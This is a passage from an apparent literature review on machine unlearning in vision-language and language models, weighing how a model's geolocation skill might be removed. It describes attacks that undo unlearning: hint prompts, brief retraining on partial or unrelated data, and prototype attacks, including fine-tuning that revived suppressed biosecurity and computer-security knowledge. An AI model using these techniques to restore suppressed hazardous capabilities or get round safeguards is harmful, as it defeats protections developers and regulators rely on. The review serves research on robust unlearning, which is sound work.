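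Tan and colleagues attribute most of this collapse to the fine-tuning, but they report no experiment that separates its effect from that of the unlearning. Such an experiment would require scores for the original, fine-tuned and unlearned models, and the figure has only two scores.

Other experiments show that unlearning can do this much damage by itself. FIUBench reports general scores relative to a model that was also fine-tuned, so the larger model's fall from 100 to 0 under gradient ascent must come from the unlearning step. In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model unlearn objects it could already recognize, without teaching it anything first. In that experiment, SLUG, a method that edits only selected layers, still lowered the model's average on four general benchmarks from 59.9 to 26.7.

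Unlearning can also leave general scores nearly unchanged. In *PPU-Bench* (2026), gradient ascent lowered one VLM's accuracy on the forget set from 70.0% to 52.5%, while its score on MMBench, another general exam, stayed at about 82.6%. But accuracy on the retain set, which covers material close to the target, fell from 60.7% to 55.4%.

Preliminary fine-tuning may well add to the damage, but skipping it wouldn't make unlearning safe. Geolocation at least allows a cleaner test, because current VLMs already have the skill and researchers don't have to teach it first. But without that stage, they also lose the reference model that FIUBench gets with little compute by fine-tuning on everything except the forget set.

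### Changing the vision encoder

Jia and colleagues argue that most methods act mainly on the language part of the model, which learns to avoid certain words while the visual features stay the same. To limit collateral damage, their method, HFRU, trains only the vision encoder and keeps the language part frozen.

Training starts by breaking the link between an image and the name of what it shows. The original model writes a caption for each image in the forget set, and the researchers replace the forbidden word with another, so "dog" might become "rabbit". They then train the encoder until the model gives the altered caption.

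This leaves the model confidently naming things that aren't in the picture, so a second stage of reinforcement learning follows. The model writes five answers to each question. An answer loses points for every forbidden word or synonym and gains points for a correct broader term, such as "animal" for a dog. For images in the retain set, an answer earns a point if it contains a word the model should keep. The training then favours answers that score above the average of their group:

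A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. A is positive for better answers, which become more likely, and negative for worse ones.

Jia and colleagues tested HFRU on PACS, a set of pictures of common objects in several styles. The table gives their results as percentages. "Forgotten" is the share of answers about forget-set images that avoid the target, and "kept" is the share of answers about other images that name the right object. The yes/no questions ask whether a given thing is in the picture.

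| Method | Forgotten, open questions | Kept, open questions | Forgotten, yes/no | Kept, yes/no | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 | 95.7 | 1.3 | 90.2 | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 8.1 | 71.5 | 19.2 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 9.5 | 98.7 | 1.8 | 93.1 | 59.7 |
| RMU | 92.5 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 97.4 | 43.5 |
| SLUG | 77.3 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 37.4 | 26.7 |
| HFRU | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 59.9 |

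HFRU has the best results here. It also worked on sketches, a style left out of training, where it avoided the target in 99.5% of answers to open questions. Only 0.25% of its answers on PACS were irrelevant to the image, compared with 29% after the first stage alone. The row for gradient ascent shows that general benchmarks can miss a large loss of ability. The model lost nearly all its ability to name other objects, but its general average hardly moved.

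When Jia and colleagues also trained the language part, the model forgot much less when tested with yes/no questions, which supports their argument for not training that part. In Ma and colleagues' tests on faces, however, training the encoder and projector with gradient difference gave slightly lower utility than training the projector and language part (58.1 against 61.6) and slightly more leftover traces (16.5 against 13.0). The results probably differ because the targets do. An encoder can stop distinguishing dogs from other animals, but an invented address is a link between a face and some text, and that link can lie anywhere after the encoder.

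Geolocation depends on both visual features and their links to places, so changing the encoder may not be enough to remove the skill, and it could also damage other skills. In the PACS test, no image belonged to both the forget set and the retain set, so HFRU could change everything about how the model represented dogs. Unlearning geolocation would involve photos that the model must still be able to describe. Training would therefore also need questions about the plants, signs and buildings in those photos, with rewards for good answers.

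HFRU's preference for broader terms would suit geolocation well. "Mexico" is a broader term for Mexico City, and "Latin America" is broader still, so a developer could choose how much precision to allow. The developer would have to replace the list of forbidden words with a rule about distance, since users can ask for coordinates and a list of every town and district would be enormous. The rule shouldn't only reward distant guesses, though, because the model could satisfy it by confidently naming the wrong city, and to do that reliably it would still have to know the right one.

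### Sending some examples through text

In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect the visual part of the model by changing the training data. Unlearning methods usually train the model on each forget-set image with its question. Yao and colleagues point out that a written description often contains whatever the model should stop responding to, so training on the text would have the same effect and disturb vision less.

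ModRoute determines for each training example whether to include the image. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image's pixels and averages the absolute values to measure how strongly the example would affect the visual pathway. It uses only the text of the examples with the largest averages and keeps the images in the rest, repeating the selection as the model changes.

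The experiments mainly targeted one harmful behaviour, complying with unsafe requests about images. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a refusal or an irrelevant answer to 28.7% of the unsafe test requests. NPO with images and text raised this to 46.0%, and ModRoute with half of the examples as text raised it to 97.6%. ModRoute scored 0.847 and NPO 0.524 on a measure that combines forgetting with utility.

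The method also made the model much worse at handling safe requests, which it wrongly refused or answered irrelevantly 30.5% of the time, up from 10.6% before unlearning. NPO's rate was similar, at 33.5%. The combined score depended heavily on the share of examples sent through text. It was 0.581 for a random half, 0.826 for a random three quarters, and 0.575 for all of them. ModRoute's selection scored much higher than random selection at one half, but random selection at three quarters nearly matched ModRoute's best score.

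Yao and colleagues say that their findings apply best to targets that language can easily express, and they leave more visual ones to future work. Geolocation is partly expressible in words. A caption could mention the jacarandas, the Spanish sign and the water tanks, and text-only training could weaken the language component's ability to infer Mexico City from those cues. Training on images could then target the aspects of a street's appearance that captions leave out. However, text-only training might also remove geographic knowledge that users want the model to keep, such as where jacarandas grow, so the retain set would need ordinary geography questions without images.

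### What the model should say instead

Most unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain answers without specifying what it should say instead. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) gives examples of the failures that can result. When asked about a photo of Rihanna, a model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "known" over and over, one trained with NPO gave an empty answer, and one trained on random replacement answers identified her as Donald Trump.

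To find a better replacement, Kim and colleagues looked at how a VLM responds to people it doesn't recognise, and found that it mostly describes what it can see. Its answers about these people contained 2.72 colour words on average and almost no proper nouns, compared with 0.68 colour words and 4.04 proper nouns for people it recognised. They made this response to unfamiliar people the goal for unlearning.

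Their method, PUBG, gets its replacement answers from the original model, with a prompt telling it to ignore who the person is and describe only visible features. Training then minimises

L = log p(private answer) − log p(replacement answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term makes the private answer less likely, as gradient ascent does, and the second makes the replacement more likely. A separate loss on the retain set protects what the model knows about other people.

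Kim and colleagues chose celebrities whom the models already recognised, so they didn't have to fine-tune the models first. The next table gives results for ten celebrities that the models were meant to forget, in photos that the researchers hadn't used for unlearning. Another AI model scored the answers on scales where 1 is the lowest. Each cell gives the result for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral and then LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna.

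| Method | Private information | Informativeness | Made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5 / 2.6 | 4.6 / 2.7 | 1.7 / 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| NPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.4 / 3.8 |
| Random answers | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Refusal training | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| PUBG | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.4 / 4.0 | 1.4 / 1.0 |

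Only PUBG's answers remained useful. Every method got a perfect privacy score, though, which suggests that the privacy test was too easy to reveal differences between them. The test used an open request for information about the person. Jia and colleagues' results show that a yes/no question naming the celebrity would have been harder to pass.

PUBG's replacement answer would be a poor choice for geolocation. Describing hair colour and clothing protects a person because these rarely identify a stranger, but describing everything visible in a street gives the reader most of the evidence for its location, which is the central problem in the argument from description. A better replacement would name a permitted region, say that the photo doesn't allow a closer guess, and describe the scene in as much detail as the developer accepts. The original model could write such answers if prompted with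 this rule, and PUBG could then train the model to give them.

That last phrase would often be false, since the original model might know the exact district. Training a model to deny knowledge it still has would be suppression, so the replacement answer makes sense only if another part of the training also weakens the skill.

### One photo with two kinds of question

A VLM that has unlearned geolocation must be unable to tell where a street photo was taken but still answer other questions about it. A few methods address this problem directly, again with facts about people. In *SIEVE*, Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026) aim to make a model forget, for example, a person's profession but still answer questions about their hobbies from the same photo.

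SIEVE works on the attention mechanism. An attention head's output is O = PV, where V holds the content available from each token, called its value vectors, and P holds the weights that determine how much of each value vector to use. Goh and colleagues leave P alone and train the model to shrink V on the forget set. Their two losses are

L_forget = −λ₁ · E + λ₂ · average of ‖V‖²

L_retain = λ₃ · E + λ₄ · average of ‖V − V₀‖²

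E is the model's prediction error on the text, V₀ holds the value vectors of the original model, and the λs are positive constants. The forget loss pushes the model away from the private answer and pushes its value vectors towards zero. The retain loss keeps the answers and value vectors close to what they were.

Goh and colleagues tested this on MLLMU-Bench, which has 500 invented profiles and 153 real celebrities, after fine-tuning the models on the profiles. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on forbidden multiple-choice questions about photos fell from 69.7% to 20.1%, while accuracy on permitted ones fell from 43.8% to 39.2%. Both value terms contributed. Without the shrinking term, accuracy on forbidden questions fell only to 57.4%, and without the term that preserves value vectors, accuracy on permitted questions dropped to 18.5%.

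The forgetting didn't always extend beyond the forget set. On a separate test split of altered images, SIEVE reduced LLaVA's accuracy only from 50.2% to 44.4%. Gradient difference reduced it to 30.2% but did much more damage to permitted knowledge. SIEVE generalised better with Qwen2-VL-7B, whose accuracy on the test split fell from 45.6% to 28.0%. A method for geolocation would have to generalise much further, to streets in towns that the forget set doesn't include.

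The design of these models also limits what SIEVE can erase. If the image comes before the question in the input, as it usually does in LLaVA, the language part processes the image without access to the question. The image's value vectors are therefore the same whether the question is about a profession or a hobby, and the forget and retain losses push them in opposite directions. Any selectivity has to come from the tokens after the image. Applied to geolocation, SIEVE might teach a model to block the answer in response to "Where is this?" but leave the location information in the image's vectors, where a probe or a cleverly worded question could still find it.

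SIEVE changes the model's weights. Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, leave them frozen and train two small additions instead. One is a classifier that checks whether an image belongs to somebody who has asked for deletion. If it does, the other addition rewrites the image tokens to which the question pays least attention, in a way that makes the model refuse private questions and answer the rest. Bhaila and colleagues tested this on FIUBench, with health and criminal records as the private part. (Knowledge Vector Weakening, which Goh and colleagues mention as related work, needs no training at all. It weakens selected vectors in the network's feed-forward layers.)

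Bhaila and colleagues mention location cues in photos as a privacy risk, but their method relies on recognising particular images. For geolocation, the classifier would have to respond to nearly every outdoor photo, and the second addition would have to separate location questions from all others by itself. Anyone with the weights could also leave out both additions, as with the adaptive switch for CLIP's reading heads.

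### Hints and retraining

Lin and colleagues tested how well VLM unlearning resists attempts to undo it. They compared 13 methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to forget three celebrities and remember seven others. Many of the methods that train all the weights failed before any attack. Gradient ascent and NPO almost completely stopped the model from naming the three, but its accuracy on the other seven fell from 81.1% to below 5%.

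In the first attack, the researchers added a hint to the question. For Alex Ferguson, the hint described a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams, without naming him. This reduced the share of answers that avoided the forgotten name from 95.7% to 67.3% for SLUG and from 54.0% to 20.7% for RMU. For HFRU, the share stayed at 99.7%. A user could do the same with geolocation by telling the model which country a photo comes from and asking only for the city.

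The second attack retrained the unlearned models on photos of the forgotten people. Retraining on 1% of the photos, about a dozen, undid more than 80% of SLUG's forgetting. MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights it scores as most relevant to the target, was the most resistant. Its forgetting weakened substantially only after retraining on half of the photos, or three quarters when the researchers reworded the questions. But before any retraining, when a question named a forgotten celebrity and asked whether the photo showed that person, the MMUnlearner model failed to deny it 41% of the time.

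Retraining on unrelated pictures of objects from PACS didn't restore the model's knowledge of the celebrities. It mainly damaged its knowledge of the other seven people.

The five researchers who ran this study also developed HFRU, so HFRU's strong results deserve some caution, although the researchers report that MMUnlearner resisted retraining better. The main results also lack a reference model that never knew the three celebrities, and such a model may not need many photos to learn their faces.

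### No direct test of geolocation yet

A literature search in December 2026 found no attempt to remove geolocation from a VLM's weights. The closest work protects photos rather than changing the model. *GeoShield* (2025), for example, makes small changes to an image so that VLMs have trouble telling where it was taken. The model keeps its skill and can still use it on unaltered photos.

The closest evidence comes from methods that worked on a handful of objects or people. HFRU is probably the most promising starting point, because it changed visual recognition itself and its effect carried over to an unseen style of picture. The simplest informative experiment would apply HFRU to street photos from some countries, then test the model on street photos from others. If the model could still locate the new photos, it would have forgotten places but kept the skill. If it could not, researchers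 would also need to test whether it could read the signs and name the trees in the same photos, to see whether it had lost general competence too.

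## What brief retraining brings back

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, retraining on photos undid most of SLUG's forgetting. But those photos showed the same celebrities as the test, so the model may just have relearned their faces.

Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by splitting the target material into two parts. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on one and test it on the other. Suppose a model has unlearned the invented addresses of 20 people, and a tester retrains it on ten of them. If the model then gives the other ten correctly, they must have remained in its weights, because nobody could work them out from the first ten.

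The tester has to make sure that the retraining data doesn't contain or imply the held-out answers. Comparison with a reference model that never learned geolocation also matters much more for a skill than for a list of addresses, because learning a skill improves performance on new cases. Even the reference model would get better at locating streets in Lyon after training on streets in Marseille. Recovery on held-out photos is therefore evidence of leftover geolocation only if it exceeds the reference model's improvement.

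### Held-out facts in language models

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the split design to TOFU's invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small language model unlearn ten authors, then retrained it on questions and answers that left out certain books. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the retraining data mentioned *Promise by the Seine* but not *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked for another famous book by this author, the original model answered *Le Petit Sultan* and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining, it answered *Le Petit Sultan* again.

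A second experiment used the Harry Potter books. The researchers removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the retraining text. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model had answered "Emily", and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger".

In both experiments, retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing names and titles when the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder the longer the unlearning went on. In the TOFU experiment, success fell after about 40 steps of retraining, so a tester who checks only at the end may miss the recovery.

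The retraining text can come from outside the forget set. Hu and colleagues also revived hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security with general paragraphs based on public articles, after making sure that the paragraphs didn't answer the test questions. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that Deeb and Roger, also in 2024, made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU and found that training on other subjects, such as chemistry, could undo this.

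Yoon, Hong and colleagues then asked what makes retraining data effective. An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR, had concluded that text closer in topic to the forgotten material revives more of it. But its sets of text differed in size, so the models trained for more steps on some than on others. It also measured recovery only once, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues trained models on every set for the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, related text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as passages about the characters.

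They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this on TOFU by having a model unlearn questions that asked for an author's full name. One retraining set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, even though its questions and answers contained them. Retraining on the second set, which contained none of those names, restored them after a few updates.

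The names can't have come from the second set, so they must have remained in the weights. Unlearning had probably blocked one kind of answer, and practice giving that kind of answer about other people removed the block. As a remedy, Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into many sentence structures before unlearning, which made relearning harder and reduced the damage to other abilities.

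### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also loses abilities it was supposed to keep, and reversible if brief retraining restores nearly all of the model's original performance on the forget set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

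The most dramatic recovery was in Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used gradient ascent to make it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0%, and retraining raised it to 78.2%. Without retraining, accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less whether they rephrased the questions, used a jailbreak prompt, put five worked examples in the prompt or compressed the weights to four bits.

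Xu and colleagues also varied the retraining data for this model. The table gives accuracy on the forget set in per cent. The amounts of retraining data are relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

In the last column, training on text unrelated to the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues class this run as catastrophic, meaning that the model had also lost its abilities on retained text, so training it on almost any text would probably repair its general ability to handle language. They compare it only with the original model, and a model that had never seen these particular abstracts might also do well on them. The experiment therefore shows that the collapse was reversible,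 but it is weak evidence that specific content survived.

Milder unlearning was also reversible. After a single unlearning request, accuracy on retained text fell by only a few points, and retraining usually restored most of the accuracy lost on the forget set. Retraining could not reverse very aggressive unlearning because it had ruined the model. With a learning rate ten times higher than in the mildest runs, 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 0% on both the forget set and the retained text, and retraining raised it to only about 2%.

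The closest experiment to unlearning a diffuse skill used mathematics. Xu and colleagues unlearned a collection of maths problems from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on GSM8K, a separate set of school-level word problems. After six unlearning requests, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 0%, and retraining on the forget set raised it to 83.2%. After 100 requests at a somewhat higher learning rate, retraining left it at 0%. The researchers say they had no well-defined retain set for maths, so it isn't clear which other abilities the model lost. A retain set for geolocation would be similarly hard to define.

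Xu and colleagues did find one case of what they call seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. It used WAGLE, which restricts training to the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. Accuracy on retained text also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, which is a large loss for a result described as non-catastrophic. In this test, the researchers retrained only on retained or unrelated data, although a tenth of the forget set had restored performance in their main experiments. Retraining on some of the forget set might well have recovered much more.

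One way to predict whether a model's forgetting is reversible, without having to retrain it, is to measure how far its average activations have moved along the original model's two main directions of variation, averaged over all layers. In the gradient-ascent runs on Yi-6B, this distance was about 10 when the model later recovered and 133 when it didn't. But there is no fixed cut-off. The collapsed model in the table had a distance of 31.7 and recovered well on unrelated text, while the WAGLE model, at 26.0, hardly recovered at all.

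### Redirected activations

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods like RMU, which redirect a model's activations, resist retraining. In one version, they added a fixed random vector to the activations, which cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 63.9% to 26.8%, close to guessing. Retraining on only five texts from the biology forget set raised accuracy to 59.0%.

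Retraining on five texts about computer security had nearly the same effect, bringing accuracy on the biology questions back to 58.1%. Those texts can't have taught the model that much biology, so it must have kept the knowledge. Dang and colleagues had made the model unlearn both subjects together, so weakening the redirection for one probably weakened it for the other.

Training on up to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, by contrast, didn't restore the knowledge. This is the clearest sign that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always bring back what was unlearned. But the retain set also came from Wikipedia, so the model had already learned to treat such text normally, and more training on it may have changed the weights very little.

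The result also doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. When Dang and colleagues cancelled the difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's, accuracy on biology returned to 62.8%. This worked as well on a version that used a vector associated with truthful answers, even though retraining that version on the five biology texts had left accuracy at 25.3%. Retraining can therefore fail to restore accuracy even when a model still has nearly all of its knowledge. Dang and colleagues accept that their unlearning method may be masking the knowledge rather than erasing it.

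### What returns in image models

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers that had to forget individual training images. After unlearning, the classifiers still got around 50% of the forgotten images right. Fine-tuning on just the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, raised this to nearly 100%. This happened across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

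*From Dormant to Deleted* gives strong evidence that the unlearned models kept traces of the forgotten images. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% accuracy on them, and it presumably got that half right because it had learned the same classes from other pictures. The retain set couldn't teach a classifier to recognise the other half, so the unlearned models' higher accuracy after retraining must have come from what they had kept.

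Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, studied the unlearning of whole classes instead. Images of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster in plots of the unlearned classifiers' internal vectors. The classifiers no longer gave the class as an answer but could still tell its images apart from others. Briefly fine-tuning them on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore the class.

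Ha and colleagues then designed an attack that uses the cluster. It averages the vectors of a few images from the forgotten class and uses this average, called a prototype, to recognise the class's other images, without training the network further. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent, after an attack with five images per class. Before the attack, the models got less than 9% right.

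| Model | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, ten classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Boundary Expand | 100 | 100 |
| UNSC | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| DELETE | 83.8 | 31.7 |
| Spotter, weak scattering | 62.1 | 88.3 |
| Spotter, strong scattering | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A network never trained on the class still recognised more than half of its images after the attack, because features learned from other animals and vehicles are useful for new ones. UNSC's 71.1% on CIFAR-10 is only 12 points above that baseline. DELETE's 31.7% on CIFAR-100 is below it, though the attack also had to keep accuracy on the other classes from falling by more than a point, which may have limited it.

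Ha and colleagues' own method, Spotter, trains the network to push the vectors of forgotten images apart so that they no longer form a cluster. With strong scattering, the forgotten class became far harder to recover than in the retrained network, and test accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes stayed at 94%. This protection is useful, but it goes beyond removal because the network is now worse at learning the class than one never trained on it. Ha and colleagues also used Spotter on CLIP, where it cut accuracy on ten forgotten ImageNet classes from 54.2% to 0% and lowered accuracy on the others by less than a percentage point. Their main CLIP results don't include the prototype attack.

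A similar problem arises when developers treat slow relearning as the goal. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes relearning speed as a measure of unlearning and combines gradient ascent with noise to slow relearning down. Speed is informative, but slower isn't always better. If a model relearns more slowly than the reference, its features may be damaged, or it may have a loss landscape that happens to hinder one kind of training, like the immunized models described earlier.

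In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk and Polowczyk (2025) found that a few pictures of an erased concept could also be enough for an image generator to produce it again. They suggest that when a concept returns quickly, the model had only hidden it, and that lasting forgetting requires a substantial change in the model's internal representations.

Siddiqui and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Ha and colleagues' failure to restore classes by fine-tuning, probably because the two studies removed different things. If a model has forgotten one photo of a cat, the retain set still contains other cats, and training on them can help to recover it. Fine-tuning on a retain set that lacks the whole class doesn't train the network to give that label. Geolocation might behave more like the first case, because any retain set of outdoor photos will contain the same kinds of trees, signs and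 buildings as the forget set.

### What might revive geolocation

None of these experiments targeted geolocation, so we can only infer what they imply for it. If a travel company fine-tuned a VLM that had unlearned geolocation on its own captioned holiday photos to get better captions, the training would also link scenes to places. This could revive the model's ability to locate streets that aren't in the photos. Training on maps with place names might similarly revive geolocation ability in the language part of the model.

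Even photos of famous landmarks could have this effect. If unlearning mainly blocks answers to "Where was this taken?", then retraining the model to answer that question about the Eiffel Tower might also remove the block for ordinary streets, much as retraining on the names of other authors did in TOFU. A developer could make this less likely by including requests for coordinates, captions and travel advice in the forget set, as well as direct questions.

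The features that general vision needs may also speed up recovery. A VLM that describes streets well must have vectors that distinguish jacarandas from oaks and Spanish signs from Portuguese ones. After unlearning, the vectors of photos from the same region would probably still lie close together, as those of forgotten classes did in Ha and colleagues' classifiers, and a few labelled examples might be enough to attach a place name to each cluster. Scattering these vectors would make recovery harder, but it would probably also destroy distinctions the model needs to describe streets.

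A reference model with good vision would have the same advantage, however, so any model that keeps its general competence will probably relearn some of the skill quickly. This wouldn't mean that the unlearning had failed.

Precise location should give a cleaner test. Suppose a tester retrains the model on street photos from Kenya and then tests it on streets in Peru. Lessons about vegetation and sun angle carry over, so the reference model would also improve at coarse guesses after the same retraining. But photos of Nairobi don't show how one district of Lima differs from another. If the model could again place photos from Lima within 1 km, and the reference model could not, the local knowledge must have survived unlearning.

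There is also evidence that many kinds of fine-tuning would not bring the skill back. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the redirected knowledge of biology, and fine-tuning on pictures of objects didn't restore knowledge of the celebrities in Lin and colleagues' VLMs. Travel photos are much closer to geolocation than either dataset was to the knowledge it failed to restore, so fine-tuning on them most needs testing.

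### Who is able to retrain the model

The usual reply is that relearning matters mainly where outsiders can train the model. Hu and colleagues' attacker needs either the weights or access to the provider's fine-tuning service. Someone who can only send photos to a chatbot has neither, and the prompts and worked examples that Xu and colleagues tried didn't restore their collapsed model. If the aim is to stop strangers from using a popular chatbot to locate holiday photos, suppression that withstands clever prompts may be enough.

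The reply is convincing for a model that stays on the developer's servers and never changes, but few models stay unchanged for long. Developers keep training their models on new data. For a VLM, that data will often include outdoor photos, which could bring the skill back by accident, so developers would have to repeat the geolocation tests after every update. A fine-tuning service is another risk, because a provider that screens for harmful training data would have little reason to reject captioned travel photos. Ha and colleagues also point out that a model's operator often has full access to it. This matters when a court or regulator orders the unlearning and wants assurance that the company can't easily reverse it.

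Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can retrain it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed both refusals and unlearning, and it proposes a training method meant to withstand thousands of steps. For geolocation, though, an attacker might simply use another open model that has the skill. Removing the skill from a single open model would then protect few people, even if the removal lasted.

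A developer who still wants to release weights without the skill needs a method not tested here, such as training a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one or keeping the skill out of the original training.

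## Skills removed by distillation or kept out during training

Brief retraining can restore many unlearned skills because the original weights still hold most of what those skills require. A developer might avoid this by training a new network to copy the suppressed one, or by controlling what a network learns in the first place. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on language models. Their targets include Korean, multiplication and biology, which are far broader than facts about invented authors. The models are often small enough for the researchers to train a reference model.

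### Adjusting neurons and refusing questions

Removing a broad skill from a language model takes the least compute when it is done without training. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove mathematics, Python coding and the comprehension of individual languages from models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They worked on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, because neurons there take different values when a model does different kinds of tasks.

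For a method called Neuron Adjust, they recorded each neuron's values on text that shows the skill to forget and on text that shows a skill to keep, then fitted a bell curve to each set. While the model runs, the method checks which curve better fits the current value v. If the forget curve fits better, the method usually replaces v with

v_new = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Here μ and σ are a curve's mean and standard deviation, with f for forget and r for retain. A value two standard deviations above the forget mean therefore moves to two standard deviations below the retain mean. For maths and coding, the researchers adjusted at most 3% of the neurons.

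Their other method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a layer together. It defines a box centred on the average vector for the forbidden kind of question, extending α standard deviations in every dimension. If a new question's vector falls inside the box, the model stops and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained all the maths questions and none of the coding questions.

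In most tests, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and performance on other skills and on MMLU by less than 10%. Each figure is the best of three runs. Neuron Adjust was less selective. Using it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made the model much worse at one or more other languages, which suggests that these languages share neurons. An older method that deletes neurons did worse still. In a test of removing coding while keeping maths, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons.

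Li, Sun and Weng warn that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it will require finer analysis, and that their methods work only on skills that a dataset can capture. Both warnings apply to geolocation, because locating a street and describing it use much of the same evidence, and any set of street photos covers only part of the skill.

Key Space Detection might still work well as a safeguard for a VLM. "Where was this taken?" and "What kind of tree is this?" probably produce different vectors at the end of the question, even for the same photo, so a box could flag the first and not the second. It might miss a request for a short story set in the street. The method also only suppresses the skill, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who has them can skip the check. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports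 that silencing particular attention heads can also disable chosen capabilities, but the work was meant to locate those capabilities, and it offers no reliable way to remove them.

### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

Retraining results are hard to interpret without a reference model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to turn a 7-billion-parameter model into a simulated beginner at Python. Its accuracy on programming questions fell from about 85% to below 50% at the strongest settings, and retraining on the forgotten questions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Because the experiment had no true beginner for comparison, it can't show whether the unlearning erased the rest of the skill or damaged the model.

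To test whether they could remove a skill, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained a reference model of the same design on only the English. In a parallel experiment, they tried to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract.

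To simulate unlearning that removes a skill from a model's outputs, they first trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the two models' outputs hardly differed. They then retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the fastest result for each. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

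Two models can give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in how much of a skill they have. No test of outputs alone could have told them apart, so this is probably the best demonstration that unlearning needs to be tested by retraining the model.

Distillation means training a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In practice a developer has no reference model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used a suppressed model instead:

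1. Suppress the skill in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method. They tried gradient difference, RMU, and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.
2. Create a network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train it to match the suppressed model's outputs on ordinary, unlabelled training text.
4. Retrain the student on the forgotten skill, and compare its learning curve with those of the suppressed model and the reference model.

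The students relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference. A student has little chance to learn Korean from a teacher that no longer produces any. But the result depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher suppressed with RMU got 62% of the permitted problems and 6.8% of the forbidden ones right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the one suppressed with the uncertainty method. The RMU teacher's student also resisted relearning less well.

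Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a partly damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

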